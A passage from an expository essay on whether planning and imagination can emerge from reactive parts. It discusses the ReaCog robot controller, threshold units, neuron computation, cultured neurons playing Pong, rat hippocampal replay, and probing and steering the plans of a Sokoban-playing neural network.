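In the second series, two legs were displaced. The reactive controller coped in 92 runs and became unstable in eight. In all eight, the displaced legs were a middle leg and the hind leg diagonally opposite, and the trouble began when the other hind leg was due to lift. ReaCog found a solution each time. In some runs it moved back the middle leg in front of the stuck leg, and in others the opposite hind leg. In two runs the robot only had to slow down, which gave a leg already in the air time to land.

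The robot succeeded in all eight runs, which is encouraging but gives only a rough estimate of how reliable the method is. A method that worked 70 per cent of the time would still have about a 1 in 17 chance of succeeding eight times in a row. The two runs in which the robot only had to slow down are weak evidence for planning, since a simple reflex that slows the robot whenever the detector responds could also have succeeded. The six runs with a backward step are better evidence, because none of Walknet's rules produces a backward step during forward walking.

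### What the extra wiring adds

ReaCog keeps Walknet's swing and stance modules, its rules for coordinating the legs and its body model, and adds the detectors, the switch and the search network. Schilling and Cruse describe the search network as essentially six units plus three layers, each with one unit for every behaviour the search can select. ReaCog adds no new movements, but it can use an existing one in a situation where Walknet would not, and it can check beforehand whether that movement is likely to help.

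This answers part of the reply to the thermostat argument. The units in the extension are as reactive as those in Walknet. They add up their inputs, and some suppress others. Yet the whole system represents what would happen if the robot took a certain step, and the result determines whether the robot takes it. That is imagination by the definition used here, and it comes from how the reactive parts are connected.

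The comparison doesn't completely isolate imagination, because the extension lets ReaCog stop when trouble is near and use a behaviour outside its usual context, as well as test that behaviour on a model. A fairer test would include a third controller that stops and searches in the same way but tries each behaviour with the robot's actual legs, much as Ashby's homeostat tried each new setting on its own magnets.

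Such a controller might have done almost as well in the run described above. The detector responds before a leg lifts, so the unsuccessful first attempt would probably have made the robot pause rather than fall. Imagination should matter more when a behaviour causes trouble only several steps later. Schilling and Cruse report that reaCog sometimes rejected solutions that the two researchers had thought workable, because they caused conflicts later in the trial. After such a trial, reaCog can return the model to its starting posture, while a robot testing the behaviour with its real legs would have to continue from wherever it ended up.

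ReaCog is also a limited planner. It tests each forecast against a fixed standard and accepts the first behaviour that passes, even if a later one would have been quicker or safer. In Dennett's ranking it is a Popperian creature, since it rejects bad actions before taking them, but it has no scale of values like the one Drescher's creature uses to rank outcomes. It also keeps a solution only until the robot has carried it out, so it has to search again if the same trouble returns.

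The leg modules pose a problem for step 6 of the argument, that a planner should count a thermostat among the laws of its surroundings. During a trial, the search network adds one behaviour, and the other leg modules respond as they always do. Their responses are regularities that help determine whether the behaviour will work, like the thermostat's response when the household robot considers opening a window. But these modules also help produce the forecast, and the search network could not imagine anything without them. A control loop can therefore be both part of a planner and part of what the planner has to predict.

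### From simulation to a physical robot

The system was intended for Hector, a 13-kilogram robot modelled on a stick insect, with 18 leg joints that have elastic couplings. *Integrative Biomimetics of Autonomous Hexapedal Locomotion* (2019) reports that Hector climbed stairs and crossed rubble with the help of the body model, but the planning experiments it describes took place in simulation.

In an earlier simulation, *Lose a leg but not your head* (Schilling, 2016) gave the robot a more lasting problem by removing one of its middle legs. The search varied the rules that coordinate the legs and found a set that let the robot walk stably on the remaining five. In the later experiments, the search added a single behaviour instead.

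Planning later moved to hardware. Schilling's *Decentralization and Hierarchical Organization for Control of Adaptive and Cognitive Behavior* (2021) applies the system to Hector in a climbing task and analyses it in detail in simulation. *From Adaptive Locomotion to Predictive Action Selection* (Schilling, Paskarbeit and colleagues, 2022) describes a planner that starts when the reactive controller cannot recover from an unstable pose. The planner tries behaviours outside their usual context on the body model and produces a plan for the real robot to carry out. Demonstrations in three scenarios with uncertain footholds show that the approach is feasible, but three are too few to establish how reliable it is.

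### Attention, intention and consciousness

In *How and to what end may consciousness contribute to action*, Cruse and Schilling (2013) ask how far reaCog has properties associated with consciousness. In the 2017 paper, they argue that attention emerges in reaCog and that intentions and emotions might be attributed to such a system, at least in terms of how it functions. They call a property emergent if it arises from the cooperation of simpler elements and must be described at a different level from those elements.

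Planning in reaCog is weakly emergent, even though Schilling and Cruse supplied the body model and the switch and built in a circuit for testing behaviours. The tripod gait in Walknet, by contrast, was not designed in. Weak emergence does not require the result to be a surprise. Engineers intend a car engine to turn the wheels, but no single piston can do so. reaCog does not show how planning could arise when no designer builds it in, as in a puzzle-playing network discussed later.

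A robot can also learn its body model. Schilling and Cruse describe a four-legged robot, built by Josh Bongard and colleagues (2006), that moved its joints at random and used the results to choose between possible models of its body. It then used the chosen model to find a way of walking, and it could update the model when its body changed. Its designers still supplied the range of possible models and the learning procedure. ReaCog's body model is fixed, so if one of its feet wore down, reaCog would keep planning with the original leg length.

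The objection is stronger against attention. Schilling and Cruse call the search network an "attention system" because it singles out one behaviour at a time. But they wired its units to suppress one another until only one remained active, so calling it attention mainly renames a function they had built in. Walknet already contains a more interesting candidate. Touching a leg at a certain point makes it lift higher during a swing but not during a stance, so the leg's current state determines which signals matter. If that is attention, a purely reactive system can have it, so attention does not help distinguish planners from thermostats.

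The unit that wins the search is the best candidate for an intention. It stays active after a successful trial and keeps the chosen behaviour selected until the legs carry it out. The robot is then set to take a particular step because of what its model predicted, and no thermostat can be set to act in this way. The intention is modest because reaCog can revise how it stays upright but cannot reconsider whether staying upright is worthwhile.

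Schilling and Cruse add that noise in the search would prevent an observer from predicting reaCog's behaviour, even by monitoring its internal states. This unpredictability adds little to the case for intention, because a thermostat with a loose wire can also be unpredictable.

In *Mental States as Emergent Properties* (2015), Cruse and Schilling argue that reaCog has some of the properties that make up *access consciousness*, which philosophers usually explain as a state's being available for reasoning, speech and the control of action. One of these properties is *global availability*, which means that the system can use a stored behaviour outside the context it belongs to. For example, the search can select a backward step while the robot is walking forward. Cruse and Schilling say that reaCog does not have phenomenal experience, so they are not claiming that there is anything it is like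 to be the robot.

That is a real difference from Walknet, but it falls far short of the usual idea of access. A person who notices a loose floorboard can use that information to step over it, warn a friend and remember to buy nails. ReaCog makes its behaviours available to a single process, which runs only when a detector signals trouble and tests only whether the robot would stay upright.

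## Neurons, from one cell to a rat at a fork

Schilling and Cruse designed the connections that let reaCog plan, but the reply to the thermostat argument is about brains, which are made of living cells and whose wiring nobody designed. Step 7 describes a neuron as a cell that combines incoming signals and either fires or stays silent. This description dates from 1943, when the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch and the logician Walter Pitts modelled nerve cells as simple logical devices.

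### Three units and a staircase light

In the form that later became standard, a *threshold unit* multiplies each incoming signal by a weight, adds up the results and fires if the total reaches a threshold. If two signals *x* and *y* are each either 1 or 0, the unit fires when

*ax* + *by* ≥ *t*,

where *a* and *b* are the weights and *t* is the threshold. With both weights at 1, a unit with a threshold of 1 fires when at least one signal is on, and a unit with a threshold of 2 fires only when both are on. A signal with a negative weight makes the unit less likely to fire.

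Suppose a staircase has a switch at each end, and the light should be on when exactly one switch is up. Logicians call this function "exclusive or". A single threshold unit cannot compute it, because its weights and threshold would have to meet four conditions:

- with both switches down, the unit stays silent, so 0 < *t*;
- with only the first up, it fires, so *a* ≥ *t*;
- with only the second up, it fires, so *b* ≥ *t*;
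- with both up, it stays silent, so *a* + *b* < *t*.

If the threshold is 1, each weight must be at least 1, so the two weights add up to at least 2 and the unit fires when both switches are up. Raising the threshold to 3 doesn't help, because each weight must then be at least 3.

Three units can detect when exactly one of two switches is up. Unit A fires when at least one switch is up, and unit B fires when both are. Unit C has a threshold of 1 and receives A's signal with a weight of 1 and B's with a weight of −1.

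| Switches up | Unit A | Unit B | Total reaching unit C | Light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | off |
| first only | 1 | 0 | 1 | on |
| second only | 1 | 0 | 1 | on |
| both | 1 | 1 | 0 | off |

Unit C uses the same kind of rule as the other two and would fail as they do if it were connected directly to the switches. The trio's ability follows entirely from the three rules and the connections, so it is weakly emergent.

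The trio is still a reactive system, since the light depends only on where the switches are now. But threshold units can also compute "and", "or" and "not", which are enough to build any logic circuit, and units connected in a loop can store a signal. Digital computers are made of such circuits. Drescher's creature between the fruit and the cliff runs as a computer program, so it could be built from enough threshold units. Anyone who accepts that the creature imagines should accept that some arrangement of threshold units does too. This leaves open whether the cells in a brain are suitably arranged and whether they are as simple as threshold units.

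### What one cell can do alone

A neuron receives most of its signals on *dendrites*, branching fibres that lead to the cell body. Much of the processing happens in these branches before the signals reach the cell body, according to the review *A dendrite is a dendrite is a dendrite?* (2024). Researchers long thought that computing "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true, required a more complex structure than a single cell.

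Gidon and colleagues (2020) found a way around this in human neurons from tissue that surgeons had removed from patients. *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons* (2025) explains that certain electrical pulses in the dendrites were largest when the input only just reached the threshold, and stronger input made them smaller. The proof about threshold units assumes that a second exciting signal always adds to the first, but in these dendrites it does not. Suppose a branch passes on 10 units of current when one signal arrives and 2 when two arrive together, and the rest of the cell needs 5 to respond. The cell will respond to either signal alone but not to both.

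Gidon and colleagues measured the unusual pulses in living tissue, but they demonstrated exclusive or (XOR) in a detailed computer model of the cell. *Neuronal XOR computation requires temporally activated synaptic information* (2026) argues that the timing of the inputs matters as well. Even if living cells do compute the function, it still depends on how parts are arranged, though the parts are now smaller ones, the cell's branches and the channels in their membranes.

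Beniaguev, Segev and London (2021) measured a neuron's complexity by how large an artificial network has to be to imitate it. They simulated a cortical cell in detail, fed it many patterns of input and trained networks to predict when it would fire. Their main network had seven layers and 9.2 million adjustable numbers, according to *Parallel functional architectures within a single dendritic tree* (2023), though four layers did almost as well. Much of the complexity came from one type of receptor. When they removed it from the simulated cell, a network with a single hidden layer was enough.

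These figures depend on the imitator as well as the cell. The 2023 paper's own four-layer imitation needed 31 million adjustable numbers, mainly because it divided time into steps of a fifth of a millisecond instead of a full millisecond. Even a complicated rule for turning recent input into output is a rule for reacting to that input.

Moore and colleagues (2024) challenge step 7 more directly in *The neuron as a direct data-driven controller*. They propose that a neuron uses its output to steer its surroundings towards a desired state. Its surroundings are the other neurons it is connected to and, through muscles and senses, the outside world. The signals it gets back carry information about how well the steering is going. *The Relationship Between Biological Noise and Its Application* reports that the model reproduces some known features of neurons, such as imprecisely timed firing under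 constant stimulation. If the proposal is right, each neuron is a control loop with the rest of the brain as part of its environment.

*Spiking neurons as predictive controllers of linear systems* (2026) models neurons as controllers that predict, but a cell can follow a predictive rule without imagining anything. Suppose that each time a cell fires, it raises some quantity by 4, and that the quantity is now *e* below the wanted value. Firing leaves an error of *e* − 4, which is smaller in size than the present error whenever *e* is more than 2. An engineer finds this rule by comparing two futures, one in which the cell fires and one in which it doesn't. The cell only has to fire when the shortfall exceeds 2, which is what a threshold unit does. The engineer made the comparison when working out the rule, much as a thermostat's designer did the imagining behind the thermostat.

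If firing began to lower the quantity instead, a cell with this fixed threshold would make matters worse, like the thermostat with the rewired heater. Moore and colleagues' model neuron could do better because it adjusts its rule using its own record of inputs and outputs, so it might pass Kenton and colleagues' test of adapting when actions have different effects. But Ashby's homeostat also passed that test, and it imagines nothing. On this evidence step 7 stands, although "it combines signals and fires" leaves out much of what a neuron does.

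### A dish of neurons plays Pong

Neurons can adapt together even without a body. *In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience when embodied in a simulated game-world* (Kagan, Kitchen and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment that connected cultured neurons to a version of the video game Pong. Some cultures came from the brains of mouse embryos and others from human stem cells. Each had about a million cells, according to the ethics paper *Playing Brains* (2023), and grew on a chip that could stimulate the cells and record from them.

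Eight electrodes gave the culture information about the ball, encoded in which electrode was active and how fast it pulsed. Activity in one region of the culture moved the paddle up, and activity in another moved it down. When the paddle hit the ball, all the electrodes gave the same brief burst of pulses. When it missed, the cells received four seconds of unpredictable stimulation, and then the ball set off in a random direction.

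This feedback is based on the *free energy principle*, developed by the neuroscientist Karl Friston, who co-wrote the paper. The principle holds that a self-organizing system tends to reduce the gap between what it predicts and what it senses, either by changing its predictions or by acting. If neurons do this, they should come to avoid misses because misses bring unpredictable input, even though the cells get no food for a hit.

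The main comparison covered 399 sessions, including controls such as chips with no cells, cultures that moved the paddle but received no information about the ball, and simulated games with a paddle moved by random noise. Kagan and colleagues compared average hits per miss in the first five minutes and the remaining fifteen. Only the cultures that received the game's signals improved. The human cells started out worse than the controls and ended slightly ahead of the mouse cells. In further experiments, the researchers replaced the feedback with silence or left it out, and found that structured feedback was important for learning.

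The improvement is statistically clear, but only as a difference between averages over many sessions. A paddle driven by noise is also easy to outperform, so the result is better evidence of learning than of skill. *Dynamic Network Plasticity and Sample Efficiency in Biological Neural Cultures* (2025) compared the cultures with programs trained by deep reinforcement learning and reported that the cultures needed less play to improve, but how fast they learn doesn't show whether they imagine anything.

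The word "sentience" in the title caused more argument than the result. Most readers take it to mean a capacity to feel, but Kagan and colleagues define it as being "responsive to sensory impressions" through adaptive internal processes. Balci and colleagues (2023) objected to the claims of both sentience and intelligence in a reply in the same journal. The definition is broad enough to include *E. coli*, which responds to attractants and adapts by changing the tags on its receptors, though few people would conclude that it feels anything.

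The cultures may have improved through a simple process like the homeostat's. Erratic stimulation after a miss may disrupt the pattern of activity that caused the miss, while regular stimulation after a hit leaves the pattern alone, so patterns that hit the ball would last longer. A culture that predicted the ball's path might also improve, and we cannot tell from the count of hits and misses which explanation is right.

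It is also unclear where the player ends. The experimenters chose which region of cells moved the paddle up, and if they had swapped the two regions, the same activity would have moved it down. A computer turned the ball's position into pulses and the cells' activity into paddle movement. Without the computer, the dish has no paddle to control, and its electrical activity is not about a game.

### A rat that looks both ways

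Researchers looking for evidence that neurons imagine have mostly studied rats in mazes. In the 1930s, Edward Tolman and other psychologists noticed that a rat at a fork would sometimes stop and look back and forth before choosing. They called this *vicarious trial and error* because they suspected that the rat was trying out the paths in its head. Rats do this most when they are first learning a maze, less as the route becomes familiar, and more again if the experimenter changes the rules. This fits the idea that they are deliberating, but a rat might also look both ways just to see better, or because it has conflicting habits.

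Recordings from inside the brain can help to decide. The hippocampus, a structure important for memory, contains *place cells*, each of which fires mainly when the animal is in a particular place. Researchers record many of these cells while a rat explores and note where each one fires. They can then infer a location from the firing, which is called decoding.

For example, suppose cell L fires 20 times per second in the left arm of a maze and twice per second in the right arm, while cell R does the opposite. In a tenth of a second, L fires twice and R not at all. If the spikes arrive at random around these rates, the factor for R's silence and the other common factors leave a simple comparison. The expected count for L is 2 in the left arm and 0.2 in the right, so two spikes favour the left arm by

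(2 / 0.2)² = 100 to 1.

The odds also include R's silence, but its effect exactly cancels that of L's different overall rates. If the rat is standing at the fork, its hippocampus is representing a different place.

Johnson and Redish (2007), in *Neural Ensembles in CA3 Transiently Encode Paths Forward of the Animal at a Decision Point*, recorded from rats choosing at T-shaped forks in mazes. The location decoded from the cells' activity moved ahead of the rat, first down one arm and then down the other. It moved ahead of the rat more than behind it, so the cells were not simply repeating the route the rat had just taken. These sweeps look like the trials that Tolman had suspected.

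In *Hippocampal place cell sequences depict future paths to remembered goals*, Pfeiffer and Foster (2013) looked for similar activity in a task with many possible routes. Four rats searched for liquid chocolate in a square arena, two metres across, with 36 wells. On each trial, a rat first had to find chocolate at an unpredictable well. It could then get more at a "home" well, which changed only from one day to the next. For the first 19 trials of a day, each trip home began at a different well.

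While the rats paused, their place cells sometimes fired in rapid sequences that traced a path across the arena. The sequences lasted about a tenth of a second on average and covered between 40 centimetres and 2 metres. A one-metre sequence would run at about 10 metres per second, perhaps twenty times as fast as a running rat. Researchers call these sequences *replay* because many repeat earlier journeys. They usually accompany *sharp-wave ripples*, which are short bursts of fast electrical oscillation in the hippocampus.

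When a rat was away from the home well, its sequences ended at that well more often than at any other. They matched the path the rat was about to take better than the one it had just taken, even on the first 19 trials. The rats did not tend to face the way they were about to go, so the sequences did not simply represent whatever lay in front of the rat. When a rat was about to go somewhere other than home, the sequences matched that path and represented the home well less strongly.

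A stored sequence of past movements would not explain the match on new routes. The brain must have combined the rat's current position with a remembered goal before the rat moved. That is close to imagination as defined here, but the correlation does not show that the rat used the sequence to choose its path, because a decision made elsewhere in the brain could have produced both.

### Alternating between two arms

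The sequences in the arena occur during pauses, when a rat has time to consider. Kay, Chung and colleagues (2020) found in *Constant Sub-second Cycling between Representations of Possible Futures in the Hippocampus* that place cells can also represent alternatives while a rat runs. The hippocampus has a rhythm of about eight cycles per second, called *theta*. As rats approached a fork, their place cells often represented the left arm in one cycle and the right arm in the next, giving each about an eighth of a second. This happened while the rats ran at high speed, without looking back and forth.

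Kay and colleagues also found that individual cells were more likely to skip every other cycle when a rat was approaching the choice point than after it had passed. Yet the decoded activity did not reliably predict which arm the rat would choose. This does not rule out planning, because a planner would have to represent the option it rejects as well as the one it takes, but it leaves little evidence that the alternation affects the choice. *Imagination as a fundamental function of the hippocampus* (2022) treats such activity as a sign that the hippocampus represents possibilities in general, not only the animal's past or future.

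Newer recordings suggest a simpler reading. In *Left–right-alternating theta sweeps in entorhinal–hippocampal maps of space*, Vollan, Gardner and colleagues (2025) recorded from rats looking for scattered food in an open arena with no fork. They recorded mainly from the entorhinal cortex, which supplies much of the hippocampus's input, and from a neighbouring region. The decoded position still swept ahead of the rat, alternating between about 24 degrees to the left and 24 degrees to the right. Some sweeps went through walls into places the rat had never visited and could not reach. The alternation continued during the sleep stage associated with dreaming.

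Nakano, Barry and Clopath (2026), in *Decoding Medial Entorhinal Cortical Dynamics Produces Planning-Like Alternations in Hippocampal theta Sequences*, show how this could look like deliberation in a maze. In their simulation, each sweep follows a straight line for 40 centimetres, angled 20 degrees to one side, regardless of the walls. It ends about 38 centimetres forward and 14 centimetres to that side. If the simulated rat is 38 centimetres from the fork, a leftward sweep crosses the empty space between the stem and the left arm and ends in the arm. The decoder can only output locations on the maze, so it assigns the moments over empty space to the nearest part of the track. The decoded path therefore appears to run up the stem and turn left, although the sweep itself is straight.

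They then analysed recordings that Vollan's group had made from one rat in an M-shaped maze. The left-right alternation appeared at the fork, as Kay and colleagues had found, but also on the way back, when the rat always had to turn into the same arm, and at a corner where it could go only one way. Activity in the entorhinal region came first, by roughly 30 to 40 milliseconds. The place cells representing the two arms were most active shortly before the fork, as expected if straight sweeps overshoot the arms when the rat gets close. Sweeps that followed the track would have produced the most activity at the fork itself.

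This geometry may also explain why Kay's rats showed less cycle skipping after the choice. When a rat runs down a straight stem with no fork ahead, leftward and rightward sweeps both fall nearest to the stem, so the same cells can fire in every cycle.

The mechanism behind the alternation could be very simple. *A systems model of alternating theta sweeps via firing rate adaptation* (2025) attributes it to cells firing less readily for a while after they have been active. After a sweep to the left, the cells for that side are less responsive, so the next sweep goes right. Such a circuit would keep sampling the surroundings even when the animal had nothing to decide.

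The recordings from the maze come from a single rat, so the result needs repeating. An automatic process that brings up places on both sides could still give a planner options, just as random noise in reaCog's search helps give it behaviours to test. Wikenheiser and Redish (2015), in *Hippocampal theta sequences reflect current goals*, found that the sequences depend partly on where the rat is heading, so they are not a fixed scan. Other recordings suggest that sequences in the hippocampus cover the alternatives while sequences in the prefrontal cortex predict the choice. But alternation alone is no longer good evidence that a rat is weighing up two futures.

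### Bringing a distant place to mind

Even if the alternation is automatic, a rat might also be able to represent a distant place when it has a reason to. Lai, Tanaka and colleagues (2023), in *Volitional activation of remote place representations with a hippocampal brain-machine interface*, tested this by letting rats control a virtual world with their place cells. Each rat first ran on a treadmill to a series of goals in a virtual arena, while a computer learned to decode its location from activity in its hippocampus. The researchers then disconnected the treadmill. In one task, called Jumper, the rat moved to whatever location its brain activity represented. Reaching a goal took 15 seconds on average, compared with 7 seconds on the treadmill, although smoothing the signal accounted for a few seconds of the difference.

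The rats mostly kept running on the disconnected treadmill at first, but ran less in later trials. They stayed still in 10 of 161 trials and reached the goal in all 10. In their analysis, the researchers kept the rats' actual paths but moved the goals. The paths would have taken much longer to reach the new goals, so the rats were not just wandering through their mental maps until they happened on the right place.

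In the second task, called Jedi, the rat stayed in the middle of the arena and its brain activity moved an object instead. The rat received a reward for as long as the object touched the goal. It kept the treadmill still for 38 periods of at least 8 seconds, and in 34 of them it moved the object to the goal or held it there. The longest such period was 44 seconds.

The activity resembled the pattern for the same place during actual running, and it lasted seconds, far longer than a replay sequence. Performance in the second task did not depend on the short bursts of activity in which replay usually occurs. Lai and colleagues therefore leave open whether rats have any voluntary control over replay. Three rats learned the tasks within a few sessions, and a fourth failed both.

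These experiments show that rats can activate and hold a representation of a distant place, which imagination requires. They do not show a rat working out the result of an action. The rats could see the goal and watch themselves or the object move, so they might have controlled the display by feedback, keeping whatever activity brought the goal closer. A later experiment, reported in *Closed-loop modulation of remote hippocampal representations with neurofeedback* (2025), removes part of this difficulty. Rats received rewards for representing locations that the experimenters had chosen, with no cue to indicate which one. They learned to do this and could switch when the target changed. Their representations usually jumped straight to the target area instead of moving there gradually.

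### Replay of places that no longer pay

The most serious evidence against reading replay as planning comes from an experiment designed to separate the next choice from past rewards. In the arena, the home well was both the rat's destination and a place where it had repeatedly been rewarded. Gillespie, Astudillo Maya and colleagues (2021), in *Hippocampal replay reflects specific past experiences rather than a plan for subsequent choice*, trained four rats in a maze with eight arms, only one of which gave a large reward. After a rat had collected 4 to 15 rewards there, the reward moved to another arm without warning, and the rat had to search again. Before each choice, the rat had to hold its nose in a port for 2 to 20 seconds, which left plenty of time to plan.

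If replay before the choice had been random, each of the eight arms would have appeared in 12.5 per cent of the events. While the rats searched for a new goal, the previous goal arm appeared in about 20 per cent. The arm a rat was about to choose appeared only slightly more often than chance, and not in every rat. This hardly changed once the rats had found the new goal and were returning to it repeatedly. Arms that a rat had not visited recently also appeared more often than those it had just visited.

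Replay also had no detectable effect on what the rats did next. Many trials contained no replay of the chosen arm. Mistakes were not caused by too little replay of the correct arm, and in two rats the arm they were about to choose was replayed *more* often before mistakes. Data on how often each relevant arm was replayed barely helped a statistical model tell correct trials from mistakes. Replay of the old goal did not change how likely a rat was to go there. Gillespie and colleagues conclude that replay helps preserve memories of previously rewarding places and memories in danger of fading.

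They also offer an explanation for the earlier result. In their maze, replay of the current goal became consistently more common only after a rat had received about five rewards there. The home well in Pfeiffer and Foster's arena gave rewards all day, so it might have appeared often in replay because of that history and not because the rat planned to go there. This would explain the many sequences that ended at home, but it explains less well those that matched the rat's path when it was about to go somewhere else.

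Planning would also have been more useful in the arena, where a rat had to find a new route to the home well from each starting point. In the eight-arm maze, a well-trained rat only had to remember which arm was rewarded and take a familiar route there. A rule such as "go to the third arm until it stops giving rewards" would have been enough. The maze experiment shows convincingly that replay need not be a plan, even when a rat has time to make one, but the rats may have had little reason to plan.

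*Distinct replay signatures for prospective decision-making and memory preservation* (Wimmer, Liu and colleagues, 2023) supports this distinction in people. Before a choice, participants' brains replayed possible future paths more when planning was more useful. After the outcome, when there was no choice to prepare for, replay favoured paths they had visited less in the recent past. Replay may therefore serve planning before a choice and memory after the outcome.

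Recent studies in rats give mixed evidence that replay is used for planning. In *Long-Term Memory Updating Parallels Altered Awake and Sleep Hippocampal Replays* (2025), replay at the start of a maze predicted the next choice in only one of the three periods the researchers compared. The timing of replay can also be evidence against planning. *Enhanced Reactivation of Remapping Place Cells during Aversive Learning* (2023) found that nearly all replay occurred at the main reward site between trials, and very little occurred where the rats made their choices.

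Replay may also prepare choices long before they arise. The review *The hippocampus as a generative model* describes theories in which replay trains an internal model to improve later behaviour instead of deciding what the animal does next. While resting, a rat might mentally combine two familiar paths into a shortcut and become more likely to take it. The next day it could take the shortcut by habit. At the fork it would then be a reactive system, and an experimenter who looked only at that moment would find no planning, even though the rat's policy came partly from outcomes it had imagined the day before.

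### Interrupting replay

Researchers have tried to stop replay to find out whether it affects behaviour. A computer detects the start of a sharp-wave ripple and triggers a small electrical pulse that cuts it short. Jadhav and colleagues (2012) did this while rats learned a maze with three arms. The rats had trouble when they had to remember which outer arm they had visited last and go to the other one, but not when they had to return to the centre arm, which was always the right move from either side.

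This suggests that ripples contribute to choices that depend on recent memory, but it does not show how. Without ripples, the rats might have been unable to consider the two outer arms, or they might have forgotten which one they had come from.

The same ambiguity affects an experiment on hesitation. Papale, Zielinski and colleagues (2016) found that rats looked back and forth more at the fork when the researchers disrupted their ripples. Rats also tended to hesitate less after having more ripples at the reward site. Perhaps rats do some of their planning through replay at the reward site, so a rat that loses it has more to work out at the fork. But the disruption could also cause hesitation by weakening a rat's memory of the maze, which would leave it less sure where to go.

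Newer disruption experiments strengthen the case for learning. *Offline generative network reconfiguration guides insight-like accelerated learning by assimilation into schema* (2026) reports that interrupting ripples in four rats during sleep and rest after learning interfered with their ability to use what they already knew to learn new associations quickly. The interruptions came after learning rather than right before a choice, so the result fits the view that replay prepares for later behaviour.

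Widloski and Foster (2025), in *Replay without sharp wave ripples in a spatial memory task*, found that replay can occur without ripples. In all these experiments, a pulse triggered by a ripple may therefore leave some replay intact, and a rat that still chooses well might be using it. The pulse also removes a whole replay event regardless of which place it represents, so the experiments provide little evidence about whether the content matters.

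Evidence from people connects the hippocampus to imagination more directly. Patients with amnesia from hippocampal damage often struggle to imagine new scenes as well as to remember old ones, which shows that some imagination depends on these neurons. But the damage removes many connections at once, so these cases do not identify which connections produce a forecast or compare it with another.

A better test would change the content of a representation without changing anything else in the brain. The household robot acted on a wrong prediction after it received a false report about a window. An experimenter could similarly teach a rat that two distant places hold different rewards, wait until it reaches the fork, and activate the neural pattern for one of them. If the rat's choice changed, and changed again when that place lost its value, that would be good evidence that the rat was using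 the pattern as a forecast. The neurofeedback experiments are a step towards this test because they show that rats can produce such patterns on demand.

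## A puzzle-playing network that learned to plan

Unlike reaCog, a network that plays the puzzle game Sokoban acquired its planning connections through training, and researchers have since traced the workings of many of those connections.

### Sokoban and the network

In Sokoban, a player walks around a small warehouse and pushes boxes onto marked targets. The player cannot pull, so a box pushed into a corner stays there and the puzzle may become unsolvable. Other mistakes are harder to spot, such as leaving a box in a doorway, where it may block the way to another box that the player won't need until thirty moves later.

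In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) trained a network on 900,000 of these puzzles, each with four boxes on a ten-by-ten grid. The network earned 10 points for finishing a puzzle and 1 for pushing a box onto a target. It lost 1 for pushing a box off a target and a small amount for every step. Training strengthened whatever led to more reward than expected. Researchers call such training *model-free* because nobody gives the network a model of the game or a procedure for searching through moves.

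The network has three layers, and each layer keeps 32 numbers for every square of the board. To update a number, the network adds up weighted signals, mostly from the same square and its neighbours, and passes the total through a smooth version of a threshold. It then multiplies some of the results together. The network runs through its layers three times before each move and keeps its state for the next move. Each unit only reacts to its inputs, like the units that controlled the staircase light.

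After a billion steps of training, the network solved 99 per cent of test puzzles it had not seen. Another network, with a built-in procedure for imagining moves, solved 84 per cent. But an ordinary image-processing network with no memory solved 92 per cent, so a high score alone is poor evidence of planning.

Guez and colleagues also made the trained network wait for up to ten steps before its first move. Its results on harder puzzles improved by about 5 per cent, although it received no new information. The network may have used the extra time to plan. But signals in it travel mainly from square to square, so even a reactive rule might need several rounds of processing to combine information from the whole board.

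Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, found that a network of the same design sometimes gains extra time to compute by walking the player in a circle early in a puzzle, without touching a box, even though every step lowers the score. When they forced the network to wait for six steps at the start, about three-quarters of the early circles disappeared. They also retrained it with a "stay still" action that had a smaller penalty than walking, and it then replaced many of the circles with waiting.

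### Reading the plan from the network

Behaviour cannot show whether the network represents anything about the future. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Bush, Chung and colleagues therefore trained simple classifiers to read the network's internal state. For each square, one classifier received the 32 numbers that one layer held there and predicted whether the player would later push a box off that square and, if so, the direction of the next such push. A second classifier did the same for the player's own movements.

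The classifiers were deliberately weak. Each one multiplied the 32 numbers by a set of weights for each of five answers (up, down, left, right and never) and chose the answer with the highest total. It could not work out a route by itself, so it could succeed only if the network had already done most of the computation.

In the second layer, 91 per cent of the classifier's "up" labels were correct, and it found 92 per cent of the squares from which a box later went up. Results for the other directions were similar. A classifier that used the board itself, including each square's eight neighbours, found only 31 per cent of the "up" squares. Predictions of the player's movements were somewhat less accurate than those for boxes.

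When Bush and colleagues drew the predicted pushes as arrows on the board, the arrows usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. These routes grew over the first few steps, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, often several at a time. Some changed as they grew. In one puzzle, the first route took a box up through a short corridor, but the player could not have got underneath the box to push it. The arrows then shifted to a longer route. In other puzzles, the routes for two boxes first led to the same target, and one of them later switched to another target.

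The network could also revise a route when the experimenters added a wall across it during play. It was less reliable when they removed a wall to open a shortcut, which it sometimes failed to use.

### Changing the plan and then the behaviour

A classifier can detect information in a network that the network never uses. To test whether the network used the arrows, Bush and colleagues changed them. Let *g* be the list of 32 numbers at a square and *w* the classifier's list of weights for "up". The classifier's score for "up" is *w · g*, the sum of the products of matching entries. Replacing *g* with *g + w* raises that score by *w · w*, which is always positive. The experimenters can therefore add an "up" arrow to the network's internal numbers for a square without changing the board.

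They built 200 puzzles in which the player could reach the boxes by a short path or a long one, and another 200 in which a box could take a short or a long route to its target. Without intervention, the network chose the short option. They then wrote "never" along the short option and a direction at the start of the long one. For comparison, they repeated the experiment with random lists of the same size.

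| Layer changed | Player takes long path | With random lists | Box takes long route | With random lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| Second | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| Third | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The arrows elsewhere on the board also changed, forming a new plan along the long option. The results for random lists varied widely, so the first-layer result for boxes is not strong. Writing "never" on the short option also accounted for much of the effect, especially for the player's path.

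These puzzles were simple and designed for the experiment. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues changed the direction in which the network planned to push a box on difficult standard puzzles, and its action changed to match in 49 per cent of cases. The figure rose to 82.5 per cent when they counted a case as a success if the change worked for at least one alternative direction that did not obviously strand the box. When they stopped interfering, the network usually returned to a better plan.

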